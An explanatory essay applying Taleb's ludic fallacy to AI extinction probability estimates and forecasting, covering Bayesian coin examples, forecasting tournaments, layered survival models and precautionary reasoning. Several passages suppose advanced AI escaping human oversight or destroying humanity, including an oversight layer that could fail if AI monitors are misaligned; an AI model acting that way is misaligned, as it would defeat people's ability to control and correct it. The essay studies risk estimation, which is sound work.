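# The ludic fallacy in debates about AI risk estimates and AI benchmarks

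## What is the ludic fallacy?

The ludic fallacy is the mistake of treating real-world uncertainty as if it had the fixed rules and known odds of a game. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, coined the term from *ludus*, Latin for game, and devoted a chapter to it in *The Black Swan* (2007), his book on rare events with enormous consequences. Taleb was thinking mostly of finance, but his criticism is also relevant when people put a single probability on an AI catastrophe or treat a model's test scores as a measure of what it can do in the world. Few writers on AI use the term (Filip Piekniewski did in a 2016 essay), but many make much the same argument in other words.

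Taleb also posted a draft of the chapter, *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, which differs slightly from the printed version but defines the fallacy the same way. Taleb writes that the uncertainty of real life has little connection to "the sterilized ones we encounter in exams and games". His entry in the book's *Glossary* mentions only "the narrow world of games and dice", but including exams widens the idea considerably. A game comes with its odds and an exam comes with its questions and marking scheme, so in both cases somebody has decided beforehand what counts. The draft also has a clause, missing from the book, about how the mindset of people who do very well in exams may hinder their understanding of the real world.

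### Ninety-nine heads

Taleb explains the fallacy through two characters. Dr. John is an engineer turned actuary who runs risk-management programs for an insurance company. Fat Tony is a dealmaker with a Brooklyn manner whose motto is "Finding who the sucker is." Taleb writes that Dr. John would beat Tony in any IQ test but lose to him at anything outside the classroom. He asks them both to assume that a coin is fair. If it comes up heads 99 times in a row, what are the odds of tails on the next throw?

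Dr. John answers one half, because he accepts the premise that the coin is fair and the throws are independent. Tony answers no more than 1 percent, because he thinks the coin must be loaded.

Dr. John's answer is correct for the question as posed, which assumes that the coin is fair. Tony rejects that assumption, and Taleb agrees with him, because the assumption is far more likely to be false than a fair coin is to land heads 99 times in a row. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much more likely. It multiplies the odds between two hypotheses before the evidence by the ratio of the evidence's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other.

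Suppose that the chance of a two-headed coin was one in a million before the first throw. A two-headed coin produces 99 heads with certainty. A fair coin does so with probability 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰. The new odds are therefore

10⁻⁶ × 1 / (1.6 × 10⁻³⁰) ≈ 6 × 10²³

in favor of the two-headed coin. Twenty heads would have been enough to bring the two hypotheses level, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Tony's figure of 1 percent turns out to be far too generous to tails if the coin has two heads. It is almost exact for a different alternative: if the coin's bias could be anything at all, with every value equally likely beforehand, the chance of tails after 99 heads is 1 in 101.

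So Tony's street sense is ordinary probability theory. The economist Frank Knight made the same point in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he remarks that a mathematician could calculate from a run of throws the probability that a die is biased. Dr. John gets stuck only because he gives every alternative to the fair coin a prior probability of exactly zero, which stays zero whatever it is multiplied by.

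That repair works once the crooked coin is on the list, but other explanations might belong there too. Suppose the coin is ordinary, but the thrower has learned to control how it lands and has been choosing heads. If the prior chance of that was one in a thousand, this explanation beats the two-headed coin by a thousand to one on the same throws, and the thrower will decide how the next toss lands. Somebody who had considered only the two coins would be almost certain of heads and could lose a lot of money. They couldn't detect the mistake from the arithmetic, because the figure of 6 × 10²³ compares only the two hypotheses they thought of. They could add an entry for "something else", but they would then have to say how probable it is and what it predicts for the next throw, and there is no formula for that.

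### The casino and the tiger

Taleb's second story is about possibilities that nobody listed. A think tank sponsored by the US Defense Department invited him to a symposium on risk, held in a Las Vegas casino. He arrived intending to say that a casino has nothing to do with uncertainty. The rules are known, the odds are computable, and the house never wakes up to a day on which "36 black" comes up 95 percent of the time. No bet pays a million times the stake either, so wins and losses average out over many tables. Much of life outside has fat tails, meaning that rare, extreme outcomes account for much of the total effect. (Taleb's later work on binary forecasts, which give the probability that a defined event will happen but not how large its effects will be, grows out of this concern.)

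Then he learned that the casino's own worst losses had come from outside its gambling models. The draft speaks of the six largest losses, incurred or narrowly avoided, and *The Black Swan* of the four largest; both texts go on to describe the same four:

- A tiger maimed a star of the Siegfried & Roy show, which cost the casino around $100 million. Its planners had imagined the animal leaping into the crowd, but not turning on the man who had reared it.
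- A contractor, hurt during building work and insulted by the settlement offered to him, tried to dynamite the building.
- An employee whose job was to mail tax forms about gamblers' winnings hid them in boxes under his desk for years. The casino came close to losing its license.
- Kidnappers took the owner's daughter, and he broke gambling law by dipping into the casino's funds for the ransom.

Taleb estimated that these actual and potential losses from outside the casino's models were close to 1,000 times as large as the risks the models covered, even though the casino had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and surveillance.

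Taleb calls the ratio a "back-of-the-envelope calculation". He bases it on one anecdote, does not show his working, and counts disasters that never happened along with money actually lost. Press reports cast further doubt on it. Taleb names no casino, but Siegfried & Roy performed at the Mirage. According to Las Vegas Sun's *MGM MIRAGE profit falls*, the owner expected a one-time charge of $4 million for closing the show, about $2.5 million in lost cash flow that quarter and up to $12.5 million the next year, for a total of up to about $19 million. An analyst in Travel Weekly's *Fate of Siegfried & Roy show in question* estimated the show's revenue at about $44 million a year, so several years of lost revenue would reach $100 million. But the same analyst thought that insurance on the performers could make up for lost ticket sales, which is hard to reconcile with Taleb's remark that nobody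 came near the idea of insuring against what happened.

The gambling risks were not negligible either. The Las Vegas Sun reported that in the quarter that ended just before the attack, the company's profit fell to $47.2 million from $69.6 million a year earlier, partly because the Bellagio, a sister casino, had won a smaller share of its customers' bets. For a ratio anywhere near 1,000 to 1, nearly all of the larger number has to come from events that did not happen, such as a hotel explosion or the loss of a license.

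Two of the other losses were easier to foresee than the story suggests. Taleb calls the employee's behavior "truly impossible to predict" and the resulting fine undisclosed. The fine was public. Nevada's gaming regulators fined the casino $5 million, the largest fine they had imposed at that point, for some 15,000 unfiled reports. In Las Vegas Sun's *Mirage pays $5 million fine for cash violations*, the casino's own lawyer concedes that its internal auditors should have caught the failure. The ransom in the kidnapping was $1.45 million. Los Angeles Times' *Lloyds of London May Repay Wynn for Daughter’s Ransom* cites investigators' sources who said that the owner had kidnapping insurance covering executives and their families, so an insurer had evidently anticipated the risk.

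The 1,000 to 1 figure should therefore not be treated as a measurement. A good model of the gambling tables gave the casino very little information about several ways it could be ruined, but some of those dangers were ones an insurer already knew about or an auditor could have found. The story's more modest and more useful lesson is that a risk missing from one model may be covered by another, so it is worth checking other models.

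Taleb adds a smaller example in a footnote, which he credits to his colleague Mark Spitznagel. Competitive fighting trains athletes to concentrate on the game and ignore whatever the rules forbid, such as a kick to the groin or a surprise knife. The gold medalist might therefore be the person most vulnerable in a real attack. In this example, training does harm because it weakens a kind of attention the fighter would need outside the game. Taleb offers no evidence that medalists fare worse, and years of boxing would probably be at least some help against an untrained attacker. Some of the skill probably doesn't transfer, but we can't tell from the medal which part.

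### Knightian uncertainty

Decades before Taleb, economists used the term Knightian uncertainty for part of this problem. It means uncertainty to which nobody can attach a well-founded probability. Knight arrived at the idea by distinguishing three ways of getting a probability.

Knight distinguishes three ways of estimating a probability. The first is calculation from general principles. Nobody needs to throw a perfect die to know that a six has one chance in six. The second is statistics. Nobody can deduce how many buildings will burn next year, but an insurer can group similar buildings and count past fires. In an example Knight borrows, champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting and treat the loss as a cost of production. The third is the bare estimate. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has an opinion about how it will turn out, and about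 how reliable that opinion is, but has too few similar cases to check either. Knight calls the first two "risk" and keeps "uncertainty" for cases that can't be grouped with others, generally because the situation is too unusual.

Taleb dismisses this distinction. He writes that if Knight had taken economic or financial risks himself, he would have realized that computable risks are largely absent from real life: "They are mostly laboratory contraptions!" (The printed book omits "mostly".)

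Taleb's jibe at Knight is misplaced, because Knight himself wrote in 1921 that the dice-like type of probability is "practically never met with in business". The two men do disagree about the second type, statistical probability, and here Taleb's version is more sweeping and less accurate. Knight thought statistical probabilities were extremely common in business, and the existence of fire insurance is hard to explain if he was wrong. He also thought the boundary between statistical probability and judgment was a matter of degree, with every gradation between a well-sorted group of insured buildings and a wholly unique act of judgment.

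When people state a probability for a unique event, they express confidence in an opinion as a fraction, which looks just like a measured frequency. Such a number is now usually called a subjective probability, meaning how strongly someone believes a claim. Knight considered it "fatally misleading" to speak of it as an objective chance. But Knight also held that in a single case, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person still has to act and does so on the odds as they seem. These two views are compatible, which is one reason arguments over such numbers tend to repeat without being settled.

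### When does a model transfer?

The obvious reply to Taleb is that every model simplifies, and has to in order to be useful. Real coin tosses are messier than the ones in a textbook, for example, but that doesn't refute the textbook. Taleb had often heard versions of this reply, and a table in *The Black Swan* lists one as his opponents' motto: "You keep criticizing these models. These models are all we have."

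Taleb answers that he would rather be "broadly right rather than precisely wrong". He compares theories to medicine, which is often useless, sometimes necessary and occasionally lethal. His example of a lethal theory comes from Long-Term Capital Management, a trading firm whose partners included the economists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. In his account, the firm's models ruled out very large market moves, and this simplification was dangerous because it made the partners feel free to stake the firm on enormous positions. The firm collapsed in the summer of 1998 after a Russian financial crisis.

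That suggests a narrower criticism than Taleb's rhetoric sometimes implies. The error is applying a model's result to the world without checking that it still holds there. Simplifying is not itself an error. Gambling mathematics describes roulette very well, and the insurer's tables describe fires well enough to keep insurers in business.

Taleb sets out no procedure for such a check. His stories and Knight's categories do, however, point to three questions worth asking. The grouping is an interpretation and not Taleb's own:

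1. Are the possible outcomes listed? The gambler who thought only of a fair coin and a two-headed one had left out the skilled thrower, and the casino's gambling models had no place for a tiger.
2. Can anyone know the odds, or learn them? Sometimes they follow from the design of the game, and sometimes from a long record of similar cases. The manufacturer with the factory has neither.
3. Do the rules stay fixed? Taleb's glossary entry puts the extra uncertainty of real life here, in the rules themselves. The boxer's opponent may bring a knife.

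Roulette in an honest casino passes all three. Fire insurance does tolerably well, as long as buildings and habits change slowly enough for old records to remain a guide. The factory extension fails the second question outright and may fail the others. An estimate that fails is not worthless, since the manufacturer still has to make a decision, but anyone who relies on it needs a separate argument for trusting it outside the model that produced it.

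Taleb's definition refers to games and exams, and the AI debate has a rough counterpart to each. The counterpart to games is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The counterpart to exams is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare AI models.

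## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be justified?

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, posted that the odds of human extinction within the next decade were over 10%. The post caused an uproar, although the estimate was fairly ordinary for his field. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists several other estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has said 10% to 20%. Elon Musk has said as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

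These people are not all estimating the same thing. Hubinger named an outcome and a deadline, while "really, really badly" specifies neither. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others use it more broadly. Some warnings include no number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

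*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes a BBC interview in which Hinton called his own figure of 10% "not unreasonable", then added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### Counting, theory and judgment

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor agree with Hinton's second remark and conclude that governments should ignore the numbers. They say a forecaster has basically three ways to convince a skeptic: counting past cases, deducing from a theory, and personal judgment. These are close to the three that Knight described.

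Estimating a probability by counting requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases comparable to the new one. Car insurers have one. For AI extinction, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Most of the uncertainty is about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, and these cases don't help much in estimating that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that how well a reference class fits is a matter of degree. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro, which had no precedent, could be classed as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. But the cases proposed for AI extinction resemble it much less closely than Tetlock's resemble a Greek exit.

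A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid ending a civilization, but scientists can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of small ones they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is attempts to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. These estimates rest on much shakier assumptions and don't address loss of control.

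The only remaining basis for a probability is judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is that forecasters' estimates differ so much.

### The 2022 tournament

Most of that evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 experts on various threats and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made individual forecasts, then worked in teams, debated and revised their forecasts. The organizers gave prizes for good written reasoning. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organizers scored the long-range questions partly on how well participants predicted one another's answers.

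Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the AI experts' median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, was 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither side materially changed the other's estimates in four months of argument.

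The participants' records might help settle who was right. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. Across that question and three on AI test scores, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts.

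The two groups' short-run accuracy gives no reason to prefer either the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters generally predicted less change than the experts, and on green technology this made their forecasts more accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and the institute found practically no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. This is only weak evidence, since 38 questions is not many and the groups' scores were close together.

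Risk estimates depend heavily on how fast people assume AI will progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked a panel in May and June 2026 about the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and at 10% if it is rapid. These figures aren't comparable to the tournament's 3%, which was for extinction. For the same 10%-of-humanity threshold, the tournament's AI experts had given 12% and its superforecasters 2.13%.

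### Multiplying the stages

One way to make such a judgment less of a black box is to break it into parts. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways in which humanity might survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
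- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. So they multiply the probability that the technical plateau fails by the probability that the cultural plateau fails given that the technical one did, and so on. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. To put the total risk below 5%, someone who is 80% confident that one plateau or the other will hold must also be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would save us if neither did. They think few people are justified in being that confident. But their "doom" covers a few thousand years and includes a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction, so their 5% is a much weaker claim than Hubinger's 10% in a decade.

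The arithmetic is sound, but it magnifies disagreements about the inputs. A failure probability of 0.3 per layer gives a 0.8% probability of destruction, while 0.7 gives 24%. Cappelen and colleagues compare an optimist who uses 0.1 with a pessimist who uses 0.9. They mistakenly say the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio between their probabilities of destruction, and the optimist's probability of survival is only about three times the pessimist's.

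The layers may also be connected. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a comment on an earlier version of the paper, notes that the best tool for overseeing AI may be other AI, which nobody can trust if alignment has failed. If half of oversight's chance of success depended on that tool, the chance would fall from 50% to 25%, and the total risk would rise from 6.25% to 9.4%. (Grossi calls this roughly a 33% increase, but it is 50%.) Treating a research ban as another form of oversight that would already have failed brings the total to 10.4%.

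There may also be ways to survive that nobody has listed. Grossi adds a catch-all layer for these with a 50% chance of working, which halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate survival stories, each with its own 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. But if the original 50% is divided among the four stories, which is equally reasonable, the risk stays at 3.1%. The result depends on how someone chooses to divide the unknown possibilities, not on evidence about AI. Grossi concludes that we can't responsibly give a number or even a range. That goes slightly too far, because extra ways of surviving can only lower the risk, so 6.25% is still an upper limit if the other inputs are right.

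The inputs may be wrong. The calculation can also include model error, the possibility that the model behind an estimate is itself wrong or incomplete. If there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong, and the true risk in that case could be anything from 0 to 100%, the 6.25% estimate becomes 0.9 × 6.25% plus between 0 and 10 percentage points, or about 5.6% to 15.6%.

| Chance that each layer fails | Risk from the model | Risk with a 10% chance of model error |
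|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01% | 0.01% to 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.8% | 0.7% to 11% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 6% to 16% |
| 0.7 | 24% | 22% to 32% |

Low estimates are the most sensitive to doubt about the model. Someone who gets one in ten thousand from a model like this needs to be extremely sure of it, because even a modest chance that it is wrong could add more to the total risk than the model's estimate does. But this doesn't show that the risk is high, since the 10% is itself a guess.

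Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that there is a problem even before anyone estimates probabilities, because nobody has thought of many of the harms advanced AI could cause. By contrast, a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage looks like and mainly needs to find out how often it happens. Carpenter and colleagues consider the AI case worse than Knightian uncertainty, in which we can at least list the possible events. Taleb's casino similarly failed to foresee that its tiger would maul a performer.

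This is a serious objection to any estimate that adds up known dangers. It is less damaging to p(doom) itself, because "humanity goes extinct by 2100" and "it doesn't" cover every possibility. You can have an opinion about whether extinction will happen without naming every route to it, but you need some other basis for that opinion.

### Can anyone detect an overestimate?

A good enough track record might justify a forecaster's probability of AI catastrophe. If some forecasters had proved reliable about rare events, we could trust their estimates without following their reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record could show this reliability, because overestimating rare risks barely worsens a forecaster's score.

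They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G does the same, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, they say each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score. Under the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), they say it would take about a trillion. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

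Their footnote gives only rough orders of magnitude and drops the constants. With the constants restored, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is 0.000025 per question, and the variance of each forecaster's score is 0.25. The number of forecasts needed from each is then

1.645² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.000025² ≈ 2 × 10⁹

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 95%. So the logarithmic figure should be about two billion, some twenty times higher than theirs. The Brier figure comes out at 1.9 trillion, close to what they say.

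Both figures are for the case where F and G answer different questions, so nearly all of the difference between their scores is luck. It makes more sense to compare forecasters on the same questions. F and G then score identically on the 99% of events where the true probability is above 1%, and the luck on those events cancels out. A normal approximation gives about 108,000 questions for the logarithmic score and 81,000 for the Brier score, though a more exact count puts the logarithmic figure nearer 140,000. Only about 1% of those questions, or roughly 1,000, concern rare events, and only these separate F's score from G's. That number is plausible, because if G's 1% were right each time, about ten of 1,000 such events would happen, but only about five do.

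It takes fewer events to detect a larger error. Narayanan and Kapoor also describe a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is closer to one in a million. If none of 300 independent events of that kind happened, we could reject the 1% estimate with 95% confidence.

In principle, we could detect overestimates of rare risks with a few hundred or a few thousand suitable questions, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about reference classes is better, and it applies to the forecaster's record as much as to the forecast. As they say, we wouldn't believe someone with a good record of forecasting elections who announced without evidence that aliens would land within a year.

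Some forecasters are trying to collect closer comparisons. Harford describes a new project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The 2026 expert panel also forecast whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Experts put the probability at 62% and superforecasters at 70%, although superforecasters had been less worried than experts about extinction in 2022. We will be able to score these forecasts, which should tell us something about who understands accidents and cyberattacks, but a good record on those won't necessarily carry over to forecasting the loss of control of a superintelligent system.

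### The case for giving a number anyway

The blogger Scott Alexander has defended giving probabilities to unique events against people who object to it in principle. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him, but they argue that the estimates for AI catastrophe in particular are unreliable and that governments shouldn't act on them.

The simplest defense of giving a probability is that words are less precise. Harford recalls that Tetlock found many expert predictions too vague for anyone to hold the experts to account. Christiano's "meaningful risk" could mean 3% or 60%, and readers will assume a figure that fits what they already believed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which bewildered experts. But they could be bewildered only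 because she gave a number, and they might have agreed with her if she had called the risk "low".

Numbers also help people find out what they disagree about. After the 2022 tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labor cheaply would exist by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after such AI arrived. That would be very hard to learn from people who had only said "unlikely" and "very unlikely". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up that brought together 11 skeptics (median 0.12%) and 11 people concerned about AI (median 20%) to look for the sources of their disagreement.

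Someone who has stated a probability can also say in advance what would change it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 forecasting questions whose answers would shift opinions about AI risk. This can work even if the starting estimates are wrong, but people have to change their estimates when the answers come in, which few did during the tournament.

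Finally, forecasters can adjust a subjective probability to reflect their doubts about how they reached it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, says we must factor the "error-proneness of our first-order assessments" into the final figure. For instance, someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should say about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't use a model to calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so the final figure must be a guess. They are right, but this is an objection to calling the figure a measurement, which careful forecasters don't do.

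All of this makes a good case for stating beliefs as numbers, but it doesn't show that anyone's number is close to the truth or how much evidence is behind it. If one coin is fair and another has been bent, but you don't know which way, you should give heads a probability of one half on the next throw of either. After ten heads in a row, you should hardly change your estimate for the fair coin but raise it a lot for the bent one. Two people who both say 10% for AI catastrophe can also differ in how much new evidence should change their estimates, and you can't tell from the number which of them has thought it through.

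Hinton can therefore say both things without contradicting himself. His 10% is a more useful measure of his worry than an adjective would be. But someone whose own estimate is 0.1% has little reason to raise it just because Hinton said 10%, and would have to look at his arguments.

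## If the odds are unknown, what should decisions rest on?

Someone who distrusts every p(doom) figure still has to decide what to do about AI. If Hinton's 10% is worthless as an estimate, the true risk could be 0.1% or 40%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) complains that well-qualified commentators on AI overlook a basic safety rule that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can ignore it. A traveler can ignore a 1% chance of losing a suitcase but not a 1% chance of a crash. Ignoring the risk of extinction therefore requires a reason to think extinction is extremely unlikely, and not knowing the odds doesn't provide one.

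### Going ahead anyway

In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) also takes the odds to be unknown, and concludes that we should "take the plunge". He argues that nobody foresaw where the printing press or fossil fuels would lead when people began using them, and that nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely, including extinction. He also suspects that people talk themselves into pessimism, because a story about destruction is easier to tell than one in which a transformed society holds together. He offers no evidence for this, and four months of argument in the 2022 tournament hardly changed anyone's mind.

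Cowen's better argument is about the alternatives to developing AI. He imagines a reader asking whether you would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the long calm most Americans have lived through is ending anyway. He argues that if America holds back, it will face upheaval without the benefits of AI, which might include help against other existential risks, and China may build the technology instead. He still favors AI safety work and has funded some.

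In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticizes the agnostic half of this argument. The fallacy is to reason from "we have literally no idea what will happen" to "it'll be fine". He gives the example of astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what it would do, and nobody would find that reassuring.

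Alexander considers three versions of Cowen's argument and finds a problem with each. The first is that extinction has a low base rate, because none of the roughly one hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. But counting the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor gives a base rate near 100%. The second is that extinction is just one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, anyone could make an alien starship safer by thinking of more things the aliens might want. The third is that the people who are worried have to prove their case first. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between humans, when there was also no evidence that it didn't.

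Alexander's rule is to say 50% when you are totally uncertain, but the answer then depends on how you divide up the possibilities. He doesn't use the rule for his own 33% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, which he says comes from a lot of thought. He is right that ignorance can't justify a low estimate, but the same is true of a high one.

Alexander doesn't address Cowen's claim that there is no safe option, but that claim depends on forecasts. Cowen has to know that China would press on, that international cooperation is hopeless and that AI's benefits would be large, yet he says nobody can predict even the medium-term results of radical technologies. He also treats the uncertainty on each side as comparable, but people can recover from most upheavals and can't recover from extinction. In an interview quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, he says he has "never been convinced"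 that AI will destroy the world, which sounds more like a low estimate than agnosticism.

### The Stone Age wheel

In *The Black Swan*, Taleb argues that technology is unpredictable by imagining a Stone Age thinker who is asked for a forecast by the chief planner. The thinker will miss nearly everything important unless he foresees the wheel, but if he can foresee the wheel, he already knows how to build one.

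Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, likes this Taleb passage and contrasts it with a video by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. She says that nobody can specify what operations a machine would need to perform to build a machine smarter than us, so the prospect is purely speculative and "we should not be concerned". Häggström thinks she treats a reason for humility about predictions as a reason to dismiss a danger.

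Her argument would also apply to any other technology that hasn't been built yet. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons in August 1939, nobody could have given him a working design, but he would have been foolish to wait for one.

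We can't infer from one famous success how often such warnings come true, and experts have also predicted many technologies that never arrived. Häggström's example shows only that the lack of a blueprint is poor evidence that something won't be built. To judge how likely superhuman AI is, he recommends reading the technical research on whether AI can speed up its own development. He also argues against waiting to see what happens. Inventors have usually learned from crashes and explosions, but we might not get a second try after losing control of a superintelligent system.

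### How bad, as well as how likely

Even an accurate probability can be a poor guide to action, because it leaves out the size of the loss. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2019) retells a story about a trader who says the market will probably rise but bets that it will fall. The bet doesn't contradict his forecast. If the market had an 80% chance of rising 1% and a 20% chance of falling 10%, the expected change would be 0.8% − 2% = −1.2%.

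"The market will rise" is a binary forecast, and Taleb treats the payoffs in casinos and lotteries as binary too, with each bet paying a fixed sum or nothing. He uses the word "ludic" here for such settings. Psychologists have found that people overestimate small probabilities in bets like these. Taleb says it is a ludic fallacy to conclude from this that people worry too much about rare disasters, because the bets have a fixed payoff and the disasters don't. His main objection to games in *The Black Swan* was somewhat different, namely that their rules and odds were known.

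Suppose that two risks each have a 10% chance of causing damage greater than some threshold K, and that losses above K follow a Pareto distribution, a standard model of fat tails. Once damage has passed K, the chance that it also passes a larger amount x is (K/x)^α. A smaller exponent α means a fatter tail. When α is greater than 1, the average loss in these cases is

K + ∫ (K/x)^α dx = αK / (α − 1)

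with the integral running from K to infinity.

| | α = 3 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing K | 10% | 10% |
| Median loss once past K | 1.3K | 1.9K |
| Average loss once past K | 1.5K | 11K |
| Chance of passing 100K once past K | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 160 |

A forecaster who correctly gives both risks a 10% chance of a loss above K would score equally well on both, without noticing that losses above K average about seven times as large for the second risk. Past records might not reveal this difference either, since the median losses are fairly close and most of the difference comes from rare extremes.

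This objection mostly doesn't apply to p(doom) when "doom" means extinction. Taleb accepts that some real events are binary, and one of his examples is whether a single patient survives for a given period. Whether humanity survives until 2100 is much the same kind of question, because extinction has no degrees, although its date would matter.

The probability of "doom" tells us less about the expected harm when doom is defined more broadly. Suppose it means a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. The death toll can't be more than ten times that threshold, so if we cap losses at 10K, the averages in the example become 1.5K and 3.1K. The second risk is then about twice as bad as the first, rather than seven times. If the threshold is 50 deaths, as in one of the questions put to the 2026 expert panel, the cap is so far above it that the fatter-tailed risk still averages about 9.5K.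 *So, what's the beef with AI?* (Orsi, 2026) points out that many harms worth preventing fall short of extinction. A loss of human autonomy doesn't even have an obvious unit of damage.

### Avoiding ruin

Instead of estimating the odds, Taleb would refuse certain risks altogether. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe public harm unless it is nearly certain to be safe, and that whoever wants to go ahead bears the burden of proof. They reserve this rule for risks of ruin, meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and can't be undone. They think the damage from a nuclear accident is comparatively limited, so it is enough to weigh harms against benefits as usual. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops because these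 could spread around the world.

One of their arguments is that small risks add up. A gamble with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin looks reasonable once, but somebody who takes it 10,000 times has a 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63% chance of being ruined, and that chance approaches certainty as they continue. This assumes that the gamble doesn't get safer. If each try were half as risky as the one before, the total chance of ruin would never reach 2 in 10,000. For a series of ever more capable AI models, the total risk depends heavily on whether each release is safer or more dangerous than the last.

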